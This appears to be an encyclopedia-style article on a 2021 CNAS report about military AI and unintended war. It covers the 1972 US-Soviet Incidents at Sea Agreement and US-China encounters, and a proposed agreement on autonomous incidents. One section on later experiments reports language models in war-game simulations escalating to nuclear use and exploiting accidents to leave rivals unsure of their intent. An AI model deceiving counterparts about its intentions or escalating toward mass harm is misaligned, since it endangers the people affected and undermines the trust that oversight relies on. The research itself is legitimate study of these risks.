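# Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 report on military AI and the proposed autonomous incidents agreement

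## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and its successors, 1972 to 2020

*AI and International Stability* (2021) is a report on how military uses of artificial intelligence could draw states into a war none of them intended. The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the defense analyst Paul Scharre wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They consider several remedies, including an autonomous incidents agreement, which would set rules for military encounters involving machines that act without a human directing each move. The proposal is modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed to stop their navies from harassing each other.

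### Confidence-building measures

Diplomats class such agreements as confidence-building measures. These are steps that a state takes, alone or with others, to build trust and to lower the risk of a war that starts by accident or misunderstanding. Horowitz and Scharre use a classification by Marie-France Desjardins, who distinguishes four types:

- sharing information and keeping lines of communication open
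- allowing inspections and observers
- "rules of the road" for the conduct of military operations
- limits on the readiness and operations of forces

Under an arms control agreement, a state gives up developing, producing, fielding or using some weapon, or some application of it. A rule about how close a state's destroyers may sail to a rival's carrier limits how the state operates its destroyers but lets it keep all of them.

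The idea took hold after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Both superpowers accepted that war was possible, but wanted any war to be deliberate rather than accidental. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders, and in 1975 a conference of European and North American states in Helsinki formally recognized the concept. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) examined the conditions that produced the early measures and concluded that similar measures would probably fail today unless governments adapted them.

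### From collisions to talks

In the 1950s the dangerous encounters took place in the air. American planes flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to locate radars, and more than a hundred airmen died in the resulting clashes, according to McKinney (2019), a review of David Winkler's history *Incidents at Sea*. Satellites took over much of that work after 1960. By then the Soviet Union was building up its navy, beginning with unarmed spy trawlers that crowded American carriers. The trawlers could cause a collision but were unlikely to start a battle, but in the second half of the 1960s the ships crowding the Americans were increasingly warships.

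Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, describes two of the worst cases. In 1967 (Pedrozo gives 1968), Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan collided with the destroyer USS Walker as it tried to keep them from disrupting flight operations on the carrier Hornet. On May 25, 1968, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes over the carrier Essex and then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's whole crew.

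The United States had already proposed talks, in March 1968 according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and in April according to Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at Sea*. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement on May 25, during President Nixon's visit to Moscow.

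Horowitz and Scharre write that the two countries had been negotiating since 1967 and signed the agreement as part of SALT I, the first accord on limiting strategic nuclear arms. The dates above rule out the first claim. As for the second, the State Department's treaty series lists the naval agreement as a separate instrument, in force from the day it was signed. When the State Department (1972) sent the SALT documents to Nixon that June, it described them as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Interim Agreement on offensive arms, with a protocol. The historian Richard Moss, in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*, counts the naval accord as one of nearly a dozen from the same summit.

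The correction affects how good a precedent the agreement is, because it means a deal on conduct did not have to be part of an arms treaty. Smith recounts in *Incidents-at-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions and kept it away from political attention. The talks still needed political backing. Sonnenfeldt's 1971 White House memorandum, *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, records that the Soviet side would make its final approval depend on a second round, where it expected concessions on encounters between aircraft. News of Nixon's trip then gave both delegations a deadline.

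### What the navies agreed

The agreement first holds ship commanders to the letter and spirit of the international collision regulations. It then adds rules for situations that merchant captains seldom face. Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, sets out the main ones:

- Ships stay well clear of each other, and near a formation they avoid maneuvers that would hinder it.
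- Ships on surveillance keep a safe distance and avoid "embarrassing or endangering the ships under surveillance".
- Crews do not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, launch objects toward the other side's ships, or shine lights on their bridges.
- Ships do not obstruct vessels that are launching or landing aircraft or taking on supplies.
- Pilots approach with great caution. They make no mock attacks, perform no aerobatics over ships and drop nothing hazardous near them.
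- Ships use standard signals to announce their operations and intentions, and warn others when submarines are exercising nearby.

Each side also gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft. Desjardins describes the agreement as combining rules of the road with information-sharing. It does not provide for inspectors or set limits on either fleet.

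Under two of the agreement's provisions, the navies exchange information about collisions and other incidents through their attachés in Washington and Moscow, and their delegations meet every year to review the record. According to McKinney, Winkler credits much of the agreement's durability to these navy-to-navy channels, which bypassed the foreign ministries. The first review, in May 1973, led to a protocol that forbade mock attacks on the other side's nonmilitary ships. Winkler (2016) relates in *Trust Began with a Lie* that Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American delegation, told its members to take no interest in Soviet secrets and to admit to themselves that the Russians could be right.

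Soviet negotiators wanted the agreement to set minimum distances between ships and aircraft. The US Navy refused, preferring general standards of good seamanship, and the two sides referred the matter to a committee. According to Moss, they had still not resolved it 45 years later. Moss thinks the case for fixed minimums has grown stronger now that radar and satellite positioning make distances easy to measure. General wording leaves a commander room for judgment, but it also depends on a commander being present, which is one of the gaps in covering uncrewed craft that led to the autonomous incidents proposal.

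### The record, and the problem of détente

Studies of the agreement report that incidents fell, though few give figures. The most often repeated figure is a drop from 100 incidents a year to 40 within two years of signature, which Pedrozo takes from an article by the retired admiral Eric McVadon. It deserves some caution, because Winkler's history lists only some 250 adversarial encounters for the Cold War, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's notice of *Incidents at Sea*. At 100 incidents a year, it would have taken two and a half years to reach that total, so the two men must be counting different things. Crews also leave some incidents unreported. In a more recent message to the fleet, the U.S. Navy complains that underreporting of encounters with Russian forces weakens the American position at the annual reviews.

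How the fleets behaved in particular crises is better evidence. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean in support of opposing sides, but had no serious incident with each other.

But 1973 also fell within the high point of détente, the relaxation of tension between the superpowers, and the two governments might have restrained their fleets even without the agreement. The early fall in incidents could therefore be due to either détente or the agreement. The years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 are closer to a test, since détente collapsed while the agreement stayed in force.

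In April 1980 the landing ship USS Harlan County went to the Barents Sea to watch Soviet antisubmarine exercises, and American officials alleged six violations in eight days, with two further incidents later that month. According to Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, this led the head of the US Navy to consider postponing the annual review. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets might then call the accord broken, and that the review existed so that the navies could seek redress for violations. Cifrino prevailed, and the delegation flew to Moscow in May, though it turned down the lavish hospitality of earlier years.

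In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's channel. Admiral Sylvester Foley, the Pacific Fleet commander, summed up the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and the harassment stopped. Navy Secretary John Lehman had told reporters earlier that year that when a type of harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review and it ended. He added that after Soviet complaints, the US Navy had changed how its planes joined up with Soviet bombers. In 1985 he said the frequency of incidents was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and ...".

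If détente alone had reduced harassment, it should have returned to its old level in these years, and it apparently did not. That is a fair argument that the agreement mattered, but it rests almost entirely on American testimony, much of it from officers with a stake in the arrangement. McKinney faults Winkler for using virtually no Russian sources. Soviet motives may also explain part of the decline. Soviet leaders seem to have feared that their inexperienced officers would blunder into a showdown, which would have given them reason to restrain their captains even without the agreement. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, thought the Soviet Navy prized the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. It remains unknown how much of the decline the rules produced.

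The 1972 agreement covers only the high seas, so it did not apply to the most famous collision of the period. In February 1988 two American warships entered waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its own, to assert the right of innocent passage, under which foreign ships may cross a state's territorial sea if they do no harm. Soviet warships rammed both. Although the dispute was about whether the Americans could be there, the annual review still helped. The American delegate that summer, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, privately agreed with a Soviet admiral that the operations were needlessly provocative and recommended backing off. The two governments settled the matter at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in September 1989. The Soviet Union acknowledged the right of innocent passage, and the United States, by an implicit understanding, stopped conducting operations to demonstrate it.

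The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists eleven more NATO members that made agreements modelled on the 1972 one, starting with Britain in 1986 and ending with Turkey, which signed with Russia in 2004. Most of the later texts forbid the hazardous use of lasers, which the American, British and German ones do not mention. The broader US-Soviet *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* of June 1989 (United Nations treaty series, 1990) covers accidental entry into the other side's territory, lasers and interference with command networks.

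The original agreement outlived the Soviet Union. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the US Navy cut back its other contacts with Russia, but the annual meeting under the agreement went ahead, as Copp (2016) reported in *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents*. Russian attack aircraft nonetheless made repeated low passes over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic in April 2016. In February 2017 one flew within 200 yards of USS Porter in the Black Sea, at 300 feet and more than 500 knots. These are close to textbook examples of what the 1972 text forbids. Pedrozo wrote in 2012 that the agreement had "all but eliminated" unsafe behavior between the two forces over its first forty years, but within five years that no longer described their encounters.

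### The United States and China

The United States and China have no binding agreement like the 1972 one. In January 1998 the two governments signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up regular talks on safety at sea. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about seventy miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot was lost, and China held the American crew for eleven days. Officials did not discuss the collision under the 1998 agreement until a special meeting that September. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded the surveillance ship USNS Impeccable. Two of them, both cargo ships, tried to snag the ship's towed sonar cable and then stopped in its path.

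After the Impeccable incident, several retired admirals and academics called for a US-China version of the 1972 agreement. Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer who had advised on the 1998 negotiations, thought it a bad idea. He argued that the Americans and Soviets had both wanted free use of the oceans, while the United States and China disagree about whether foreign forces may gather intelligence in the exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea up to 200 nautical miles from a coast. And most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from Chinese maritime agencies and civilian boats, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not bind. He also objected that an agreement would give undue prestige to a Chinese navy that was no match for the Soviet one. That last objection has weakened, since he wrote in 2012 that China had no aircraft carriers and it had two by 2020. His legal objection has held up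 better. Like the Black Sea ramming, the worst US-China incidents grew out of a dispute over who may operate where, and rules for passing at a safe distance do not settle that dispute. McKinney draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history and suggests a bargain for the South China Sea like the one reached at Jackson Hole.

The United States and China chose voluntary rules. In 2014 they and other Western Pacific nations adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a non-binding text on safe speeds and distances, radio language and handling disabled ships. A US-China memorandum of the same year covers encounters in the air and at sea. The two militaries also review the past year's incidents at annual talks under the 1998 agreement. According to Marine Link, a shipping news site, US officials said in 2015 that these arrangements had helped prevent any repeat of the near-collision between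 the cruiser USS Cowpens and a Chinese warship in December 2013 or the close encounter between aircraft in August 2014. But in 2018 a Chinese destroyer came dangerously close to USS Decatur in the South China Sea. *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement*, an analysis in Eurasia Review, blamed "ambiguous and voluntary" understandings and called for a binding agreement that would force the two sides to confront their different readings of the law.

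### The India-China border

India and China have a similar dispute on land. They have never settled their Himalayan border, and they disagree about where the Line of Actual Control, which their troops patrol, runs. Agreements from 1996 and 2005 limit what the troops may do, including with firearms. The agreements did not prevent the fighting of 2020, when soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan valley and at least twenty Indians died.

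Horowitz and Scharre nonetheless count the case as a partial success. They judge that the norm against using firearms, which the agreements require and both sides generally followed, probably lowered the death toll. They cannot show what would have happened without it, and the two nuclear-armed governments had other reasons to keep a border fight small. Still, both sides kept to limits on how they fought despite completely failing to agree on where the border lies.

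## The January 2021 report: how military AI could cause unintended war, and ten general measures

The agreements on the Himalayan border restrained soldiers, who can judge what an order means. Horowitz and Scharre asked what similar measures could do once machines make some of the decisions. Their report, which CNAS published on January 12, 2021, draws on workshops held in Washington, at Oxford and Stanford, and online during 2019 and 2020. The Carnegie Corporation of New York funded the project.

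Horowitz and Scharre reject the label "AI arms race". They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, like the computer or the combustion engine, and that military spending on it was still modest. Armed forces were adopting it much as they had adopted computers and networks. They worry instead about unintended war. This could happen through accidental escalation, in which a conflict grows because of an accident or unplanned incident, or through inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act has unexpected effects.

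Horowitz and Scharre call their remedies "preliminary concepts" for further research and say they are not advocating any of them. But Horowitz was pleased that a commission set up by Congress had adopted some of the ideas, according to CNAS's record of a March 2021 panel, *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021).

### Pathways to an unintended war

The most far-reaching danger in the report is combat that moves too fast for people to control. Some Chinese military writers call this a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". A military whose machines react faster than people gains an advantage, which puts pressure on its rivals to take people out of military decisions too. Once both sides have done that, a mistaken shot could set off a series of counterattacks before anyone could step in. Decision aids could create the same pressure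 as weapons. The belief that war is heading this way might itself bring it about, if leaders who know little about AI's limits conclude that they must hand control to machines to keep up.

Competition could also tempt militaries to cut test and evaluation short, the checks they run on a system before fielding it. A state that fears its rival will field a weapon first may field its own before it is ready, and the rival may do the same. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that such pressure may have hastened the use of poison gas in the First World War. In the Second World War, Germany invested in jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters that matured only after the war.

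On the other hand, militaries want weapons that work. Horowitz and Scharre weighed that interest differently at the CNAS event. Horowitz thought the best evidence of American caution was that the military had deployed little that outsiders would call unsafe. Scharre thought senior leaders were mostly telling their staff to go faster and work out the testing later.

Cutting tests short is especially risky with machine learning, because these systems often fail outside the conditions they were trained in. They learn from large sets of examples, and some military tasks have few examples to learn from. There is no large record of nuclear attacks, for instance. A system can outperform people in the laboratory and then fail badly when conditions change, just as a self-driving car may be safer than a human driver in some settings but crash in others where a person would have had no trouble.

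A machine can also cause a crisis while working as its designers intended. Rival forces regularly meet in places such as the South China Sea and the India-Pakistan border, often under orders that amount to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". When something unforeseen happens, a human officer can work out what the order means or even set it aside. A programmed machine follows its instructions even when they no longer make sense, so a state that sends one into a crisis limits its own ability to change course. Crossing a border may be enough to cause trouble, even if the machine never fires. Uncrewed craft had already been involved in several incidents by 2021. China seized a US Navy underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016, and Iran shot down an American Global Hawk in 2019, though neither incident led to war.

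When two states' machines meet, their programs may interact in ways that neither state foresaw. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the financial markets and cite the official inquiry into the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped cause American share prices to plunge before recovering within the hour. In another of their examples, booksellers' simple pricing programs drove the price of a book about flies above $23 million on Amazon. An exchange can halt trading during a crash, but two armies have no comparable authority above them.

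Autonomous systems could also be difficult to recall after a ceasefire. Militaries value them partly because they keep working when communications fail, but their operators may then be unable to call them back. The report's precedent is the Battle of New Orleans. British and American armies fought it in January 1815, two weeks after negotiators in Ghent signed a peace treaty, because the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic.

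Automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, is a problem for early warning of a nuclear attack. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An officer who trusted the system more might have passed the warning on.

The last pathway concerns how the other side interprets a machine's behavior. If an autonomous system fires on a country's forces, that country's leaders must decide whether the attack was a deliberate signal or an accident. They face the same question when a human crew fires, but a machine's act may not reflect any person's intention.

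Horowitz and Scharre also describe how AI could make war less likely. States sometimes fight because they misjudge each other's strength, and AI could make such misjudgments more common because software is harder to count than tanks. But AI could also help intelligence agencies collect and analyze information, so that governments could judge rival forces more accurately and predict how a war would end. Horowitz and Scharre do not say which effect would be larger.

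### What later experiments found

Most of these pathways rested on analogies in 2021. Researchers have since run experiments that bear on a few of them.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people follow a machine's advice. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice, right or wrong at random, from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

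The researchers also scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of switching their answer after advice from the algorithm. The chance peaked at 25% for people with middling scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it and greater knowledge corrects this.

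The results only partly support that. Switching is the right choice when the advice is correct, and the most knowledgeable group switched even less than the beginners, whom Horowitz and Kahn consider too wary of AI. The accuracy results are stronger evidence. Among people who had done badly in practice rounds, those with more AI background made better use of the algorithm's advice, with accuracy rising from around 50% to nearly 70%. When the adviser was well tested, people switched more often for a human than for an algorithm. The participants were members of the public, and trained operators might behave differently, although Horowitz and Kahn argue that fairly junior personnel would do this kind of task.

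*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a crisis simulation that is relevant to the doubt about intent. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told that this was an accident.

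Such accidents occurred in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. The models also tried to exploit accidents. In one game, Gemini reasoned that an accident had probably made it look more reckless than it was, and planned to use that reputation to hold the territory it had gained. Horowitz and Scharre worried that a state could not tell whether a rival's act was intended. In Payne's games, the side responsible sometimes preferred to leave its rival unsure, which is a problem for any agreement that relies on states to explain their accidents.

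Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%, and no model ever chose any of the eight concession options. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but did so in every game that had one. This fits the concern about haste, but the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

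Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios, asking each question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and to threaten their use in 8% to 22%.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the gap. A model in one of Payne's games had many turns in which to cross the nuclear threshold, against an opponent that was also escalating, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers to separate questions. Their more worrying result is that the models were inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% of those questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and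 a non-nuclear one in others. Neither study shows how a model would behave inside a real command system, and Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison.

Both studies show that part of the 2021 report is out of date. Horowitz and Scharre wrote that even the most advanced AI had "no ability to understand broad guidance" and understood context far less well than people, citing a critique of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Payne gave the models a role, a situation and a verbal description of each option, with no numbers to show which was more aggressive. The models identified which steps were escalatory and inferred what their opponents probably believed. Some of the models that Jensen and colleagues tested took account of China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first when advising China.

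The older concern still applies to machines that run on fixed rules. Commanders face a different problem with a language model, which can understand an instruction to defend a claim without starting a war but may interpret it differently on another day or under a deadline.

### Second-strike forces and trust in AI

After two years as a Pentagon official, Horowitz returned to the nuclear side of the problem in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). Strategic stability here means that neither side in a crisis feels pressure to attack first. It depends heavily on second-strike forces, the weapons a state could use to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in these forces, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI.

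The United States trusts its second-strike forces, and its generals have been wary of automating nuclear decisions. Russia, which is weaker in conventional arms and may depend on nuclear weapons earlier in a war, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed craft. Horowitz thinks North Korea or Pakistan might also be tempted by automation.

AI could itself weaken a state's confidence in these forces. Drones might track mobile missile launchers, and networks of sensors might follow submarines through narrow seas. Horowitz doubts this will be easy, because a launcher can move before a strike arrives and the sea limits the power supply and communications of underwater drones. He accepts that the danger would be greater if the technology improved faster than most experts expect.

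The other half of his argument concerns how far trust in AI matches its performance. He describes three stages:

- In the automation bias period, people trust a new technology more than it deserves. In 2003 the crews of Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft after relying on a faulty identification system.
- In the trust gap period, the technology has improved but people still distrust it. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available.
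- In the calibrated period, experience has brought expectations into line with performance.

The first stage is the most dangerous for nuclear stability, but distrust can also do harm. Faster detection of a launch could give leaders more time to discover that an alarm is false, and a military that distrusts good software would not get that extra time. Horowitz adds that a little distrust could be a useful safeguard in missile warning.

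He admits that the evidence does not yet support even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability. The stages would also be hard to test, because nobody can say whether a military trusts a system too much without knowing how well it performs, and a warning system for nuclear war has almost no real attacks to learn from. He limits the argument to software for specific tasks, which excludes AI that can follow broad instructions and therefore much of what the newest models can do. The two halves of the argument call for different remedies, because training can correct an operator's misplaced trust, but a government that fears for its deterrent may automate even though it knows the software could fail.

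### Ten general measures

Horowitz and Scharre discuss thirteen confidence-building measures. Three deal with encounters between forces in contested areas: the autonomous incidents agreement, marking autonomous systems, and keeping such systems out of certain places. The other ten are more general.

| Measure | What states would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | Publish principles for responsible military AI, as the Pentagon did in 2020 | Conduct that contradicts the principles discredits both the state and the norm |
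| Track II dialogue | Let experts who do not represent their governments meet and exchange ideas | The talks commit no government to anything |
| Military dialogues | Have officers put questions to each other privately about new systems | They are hardest to arrange when trust is low and the need is greatest |
| Code of conduct | Agree on written rules for adopting AI, binding or not | A state that holds back is exposed if a rival cheats |
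| Public emphasis on testing | Have leaders stress the importance of test and evaluation | Governments may not practice what they announce |
| Openness about test procedures | Publish how they test, without revealing what a system can do | Rivals may learn to field better weapons |
| Common test standards | Agree on what counts as adequate testing | Nobody can enforce or verify them, and they may make rival weapons more reliable |
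| Shared civilian safety research | Have civilian scientists work together, as on the Apollo-Soyuz space mission of 1975 | The findings may also improve a rival's weapons |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Rule out any automatic trigger for nuclear weapons | States give up a guarantee of retaliation if their leaders die |
| No uncrewed nuclear launch platforms | Keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed submarines and aircraft that can return to base; missiles would not count | Some states may want craft that can stay hidden or airborne for long periods |

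The measures on testing and research pose a dilemma, because a rival's better testing makes an accident less likely but also makes its weapons more effective if war comes. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that states describe their procedures in general terms and keep the technical details to themselves. This limits both the help to a rival and the gain in safety.

At the CNAS event, Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology offered permissive action links as a more encouraging precedent. These devices prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. She said the United States gave the technology to the Soviet Union because both countries were safer if rogue Soviet officers could not fire their weapons. The devices make a warhead safer without making it more accurate. Safety and military value are harder to separate in AI, since software that reliably tells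 an airliner from a bomber is also better at finding bombers. Horowitz would like to find an AI equivalent of the permissive action link but says it remains unclear how one would work.

The ban on automatic launch poses another dilemma. A state may fear a decapitating strike, one that kills its leaders before they can order retaliation. An automated system could retaliate anyway, and that prospect might deter the attack. It could also spare leaders from having to launch on an uncertain warning, because they would know their forces could still respond later. If such a state gives up automation, it may have more reason to strike first or act on a false alarm.

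The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose, though accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. According to most accounts Horowitz reviews, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to transmit the launch order. If people still had to carry out that order, a pledge to keep humans in control of launch might not rule out the system unless it specified which humans and which decisions it covered.

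Horowitz and Scharre think cheating on such a pledge would do little harm, since most states would sign only if it matched what they already did. If so, the pledge would change little in the states that signed, and the states most afraid of decapitation would have the strongest reasons not to sign.

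## The autonomous incidents agreement, from the 2021 proposal to draft rules in 2024

The autonomous incidents agreement is the most ambitious of the 2021 CNAS report's three measures for encounters in contested areas. Horowitz and Scharre want it to make autonomous systems more predictable and reduce doubt about whether a person intended a machine's actions.

### What the agreement would contain

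Horowitz and Scharre outline the agreement but don't specify distances, signals or maneuvers. States would agree on rules for encounters, mainly at sea and in the air, and could tell each other when they might send autonomous systems into disputed areas. Their militaries would consult about any questions that arose, perhaps over a hotline during an incident. The agreement would not have to be legally binding and could be less formal than the 1972 agreement, but governments would probably still need to write it down so that each side knew what to expect.

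Their second historical model is maritime prize law, which governed encounters between ships in wartime. It began in the 12th century, and European states developed it further between the 15th and the 19th. Warships and privateers, which were private ships that a government licensed to attack enemy trade, were largely on their own at sea. Prize law therefore settled in advance which ships a captain could attack, how ships had to identify themselves, how much force a captain could use, when he could seize cargo and what he owed the other ship's crew. An autonomous vessel without a radio link is in a similar position, since nobody can send it new orders. The comparison is weaker for a machine that runs on fixed rules, because a captain could still use judgment.

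The main argument for the agreement is that a state can observe what a rival's machine does even though it cannot inspect the code. Hidden code is a serious obstacle to arms control because a state could not easily tell whether a rival had complied with a ban on certain kinds of autonomy. Rules of conduct avoid much of this difficulty. A destroyer's crew can see how close a drone ship came and whether it gave way, without knowing anything about its software.

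Ideally, the rules would also be self-enforcing, because a state that broke them would hurt itself. The laws of war already contain rules like this. For example, an army that kills surrendering soldiers gives its enemy a reason to fight to the death.

### Two armed vessels under shoot-second rules

A state could also announce rules for its own machines without waiting for an agreement. Horowitz and Scharre suggest declaring that an autonomous ship will fire back if another country fires at it. If every state said this and also adopted a shoot-second posture, under which its machines never fire first, the result could be stable. They compare it to announcing which side of the road you will drive on, which works if the other drivers also want to avoid a crash.

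Suppose two states have made these declarations and each sends an armed autonomous vessel into the same disputed strait. If both vessels behave as declared and their sensors work, they can shadow each other indefinitely without firing. Each side does better to hold fire as long as the gain from hitting the other vessel, G, is less than the expected damage from return fire, p × L. Here p is the probability that the other vessel survives to shoot back, and L is the damage if it does. L includes the risk of a wider war, so it is large for any state that wants to avoid one.

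Suppose one vessel's sensors mistake a flare for incoming fire. The vessel shoots back, as its state said it would. The other vessel, now under attack, returns fire. Each state's records show that the other fired first, although both machines followed their declared rules. Even rare errors add up over many encounters. If each vessel had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making this mistake in any encounter, and such vessels met 1,000 times a year, the chance of at least one mistaken shot in a year would be about 18%. A hotline could help the two governments work out what had happened and avoid further attacks, but the first exchange might be over before anyone could use it.

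Cheating is a different problem, because a state may have good military reasons to break the rules. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of submarines in the First World War. Submarines were very effective against merchant ships, but following prize law meant surfacing, which exposed them to attack. Governments had tried to regulate submarines early in the century, but the rules did not adapt and the advantage of ignoring them was too great, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. In the example of the two vessels, the same temptation arises when p is small, because a state that expects its first shot to destroy the other vessel has little to fear from a promise of return fire.

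Threats also have to be believable. Horowitz and Scharre doubt that a rival would believe a state that claimed its machines would start a war automatically, with no way for its leaders to stop them.

### Marking and off-limits areas

States could also use paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts to show how much an autonomous system does without human direction. Militaries already send signals of this kind. For example, a fighter pilot may tip a wing to show an opponent the missiles underneath, which is believable because the opponent can see them. A light that indicates autonomy is less convincing because a state could fit one to any craft or switch it off.

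Even a marking used honestly could mislead, because many systems have several modes of operation and "level of autonomy" has no clear meaning for them. Operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems and caused accidents, and a foreign crew would know much less about them. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

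The other companion measure would keep autonomous systems out of certain places, such as a demilitarized zone, an airliner route or waters that two states claim. But the most dangerous areas are usually disputed, and a state that agrees to stay out of one may appear to weaken its own claim. Horowitz and Scharre therefore expect such limits to work best where the parties already agree that an area is in dispute and have other arrangements for keeping their forces apart.

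### From outline to draft

In 2023 Lauren Kahn, Horowitz's co-author on the automation bias study, made the case for an autonomous incidents agreement to a wider audience in the *Foreign Affairs* article *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*. The same year, Founders Pledge, which advises donors, gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether such an agreement was feasible, according to its *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. On Founders Pledge's advice, a fund run by the German group Effektiv Spenden gave another $100,000 for a workshop to test the ideas.

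The workshop took place in Washington shortly after the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. Participants included serving and former American officials, military officers, diplomatic experts and staff from AI companies. Scharre and Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, led the discussion of a draft paper. One participant guessed that the group had spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems than everyone else combined had spent before. That was probably an exaggeration, but it suggests how little detailed work existed.

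Shugart's finished report, CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), appeared the following March. It covers air and sea encounters between the United States and China over the next five to fifteen years. Shugart thinks a ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic, partly because weapons that come close to meeting the definition are already in service. Israel's Harpy, for example, circles an area and uses radio emissions to find its target. He also expects each side to jam the other's communications in a war, so both will want weapons that can work without communications.

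### Why the draft covers all uncrewed craft

Shugart's largest change is to cover all uncrewed craft, including remotely piloted ones. Remotely piloted and autonomous drones differ mostly in their software, which a rival cannot see from outside. If the rule covered only autonomous craft, each side would be tempted to deny that its drones were autonomous. Founders Pledge adds that many remotely piloted craft will probably switch to autonomous operation when they lose contact with their pilots.

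By the same reasoning, Shugart thinks rules should concentrate on what a rival can check, because two states with little trust in each other will suspect violations of anything they cannot verify.

| Subject | What a rival can check | What a rival cannot readily check |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Whether some craft are armed, and with what | Whether a craft carries nuclear weapons |
| Movement | The position, speed and altitude of craft it can observe | How many craft a state has sent to an area |
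| Conduct | Whether routine encounters follow the agreed rules | What a craft or its remote operator will do in an emergency |
| Identity | Markings, lights, and radio or digital broadcasts | Which state controls a craft, or whether a contractor runs it |
| Control | Nothing directly | Whether a person or software is steering |
| Response to a loss | Nothing in advance | How a state will react if a rival damages, seizes or destroys its craft |

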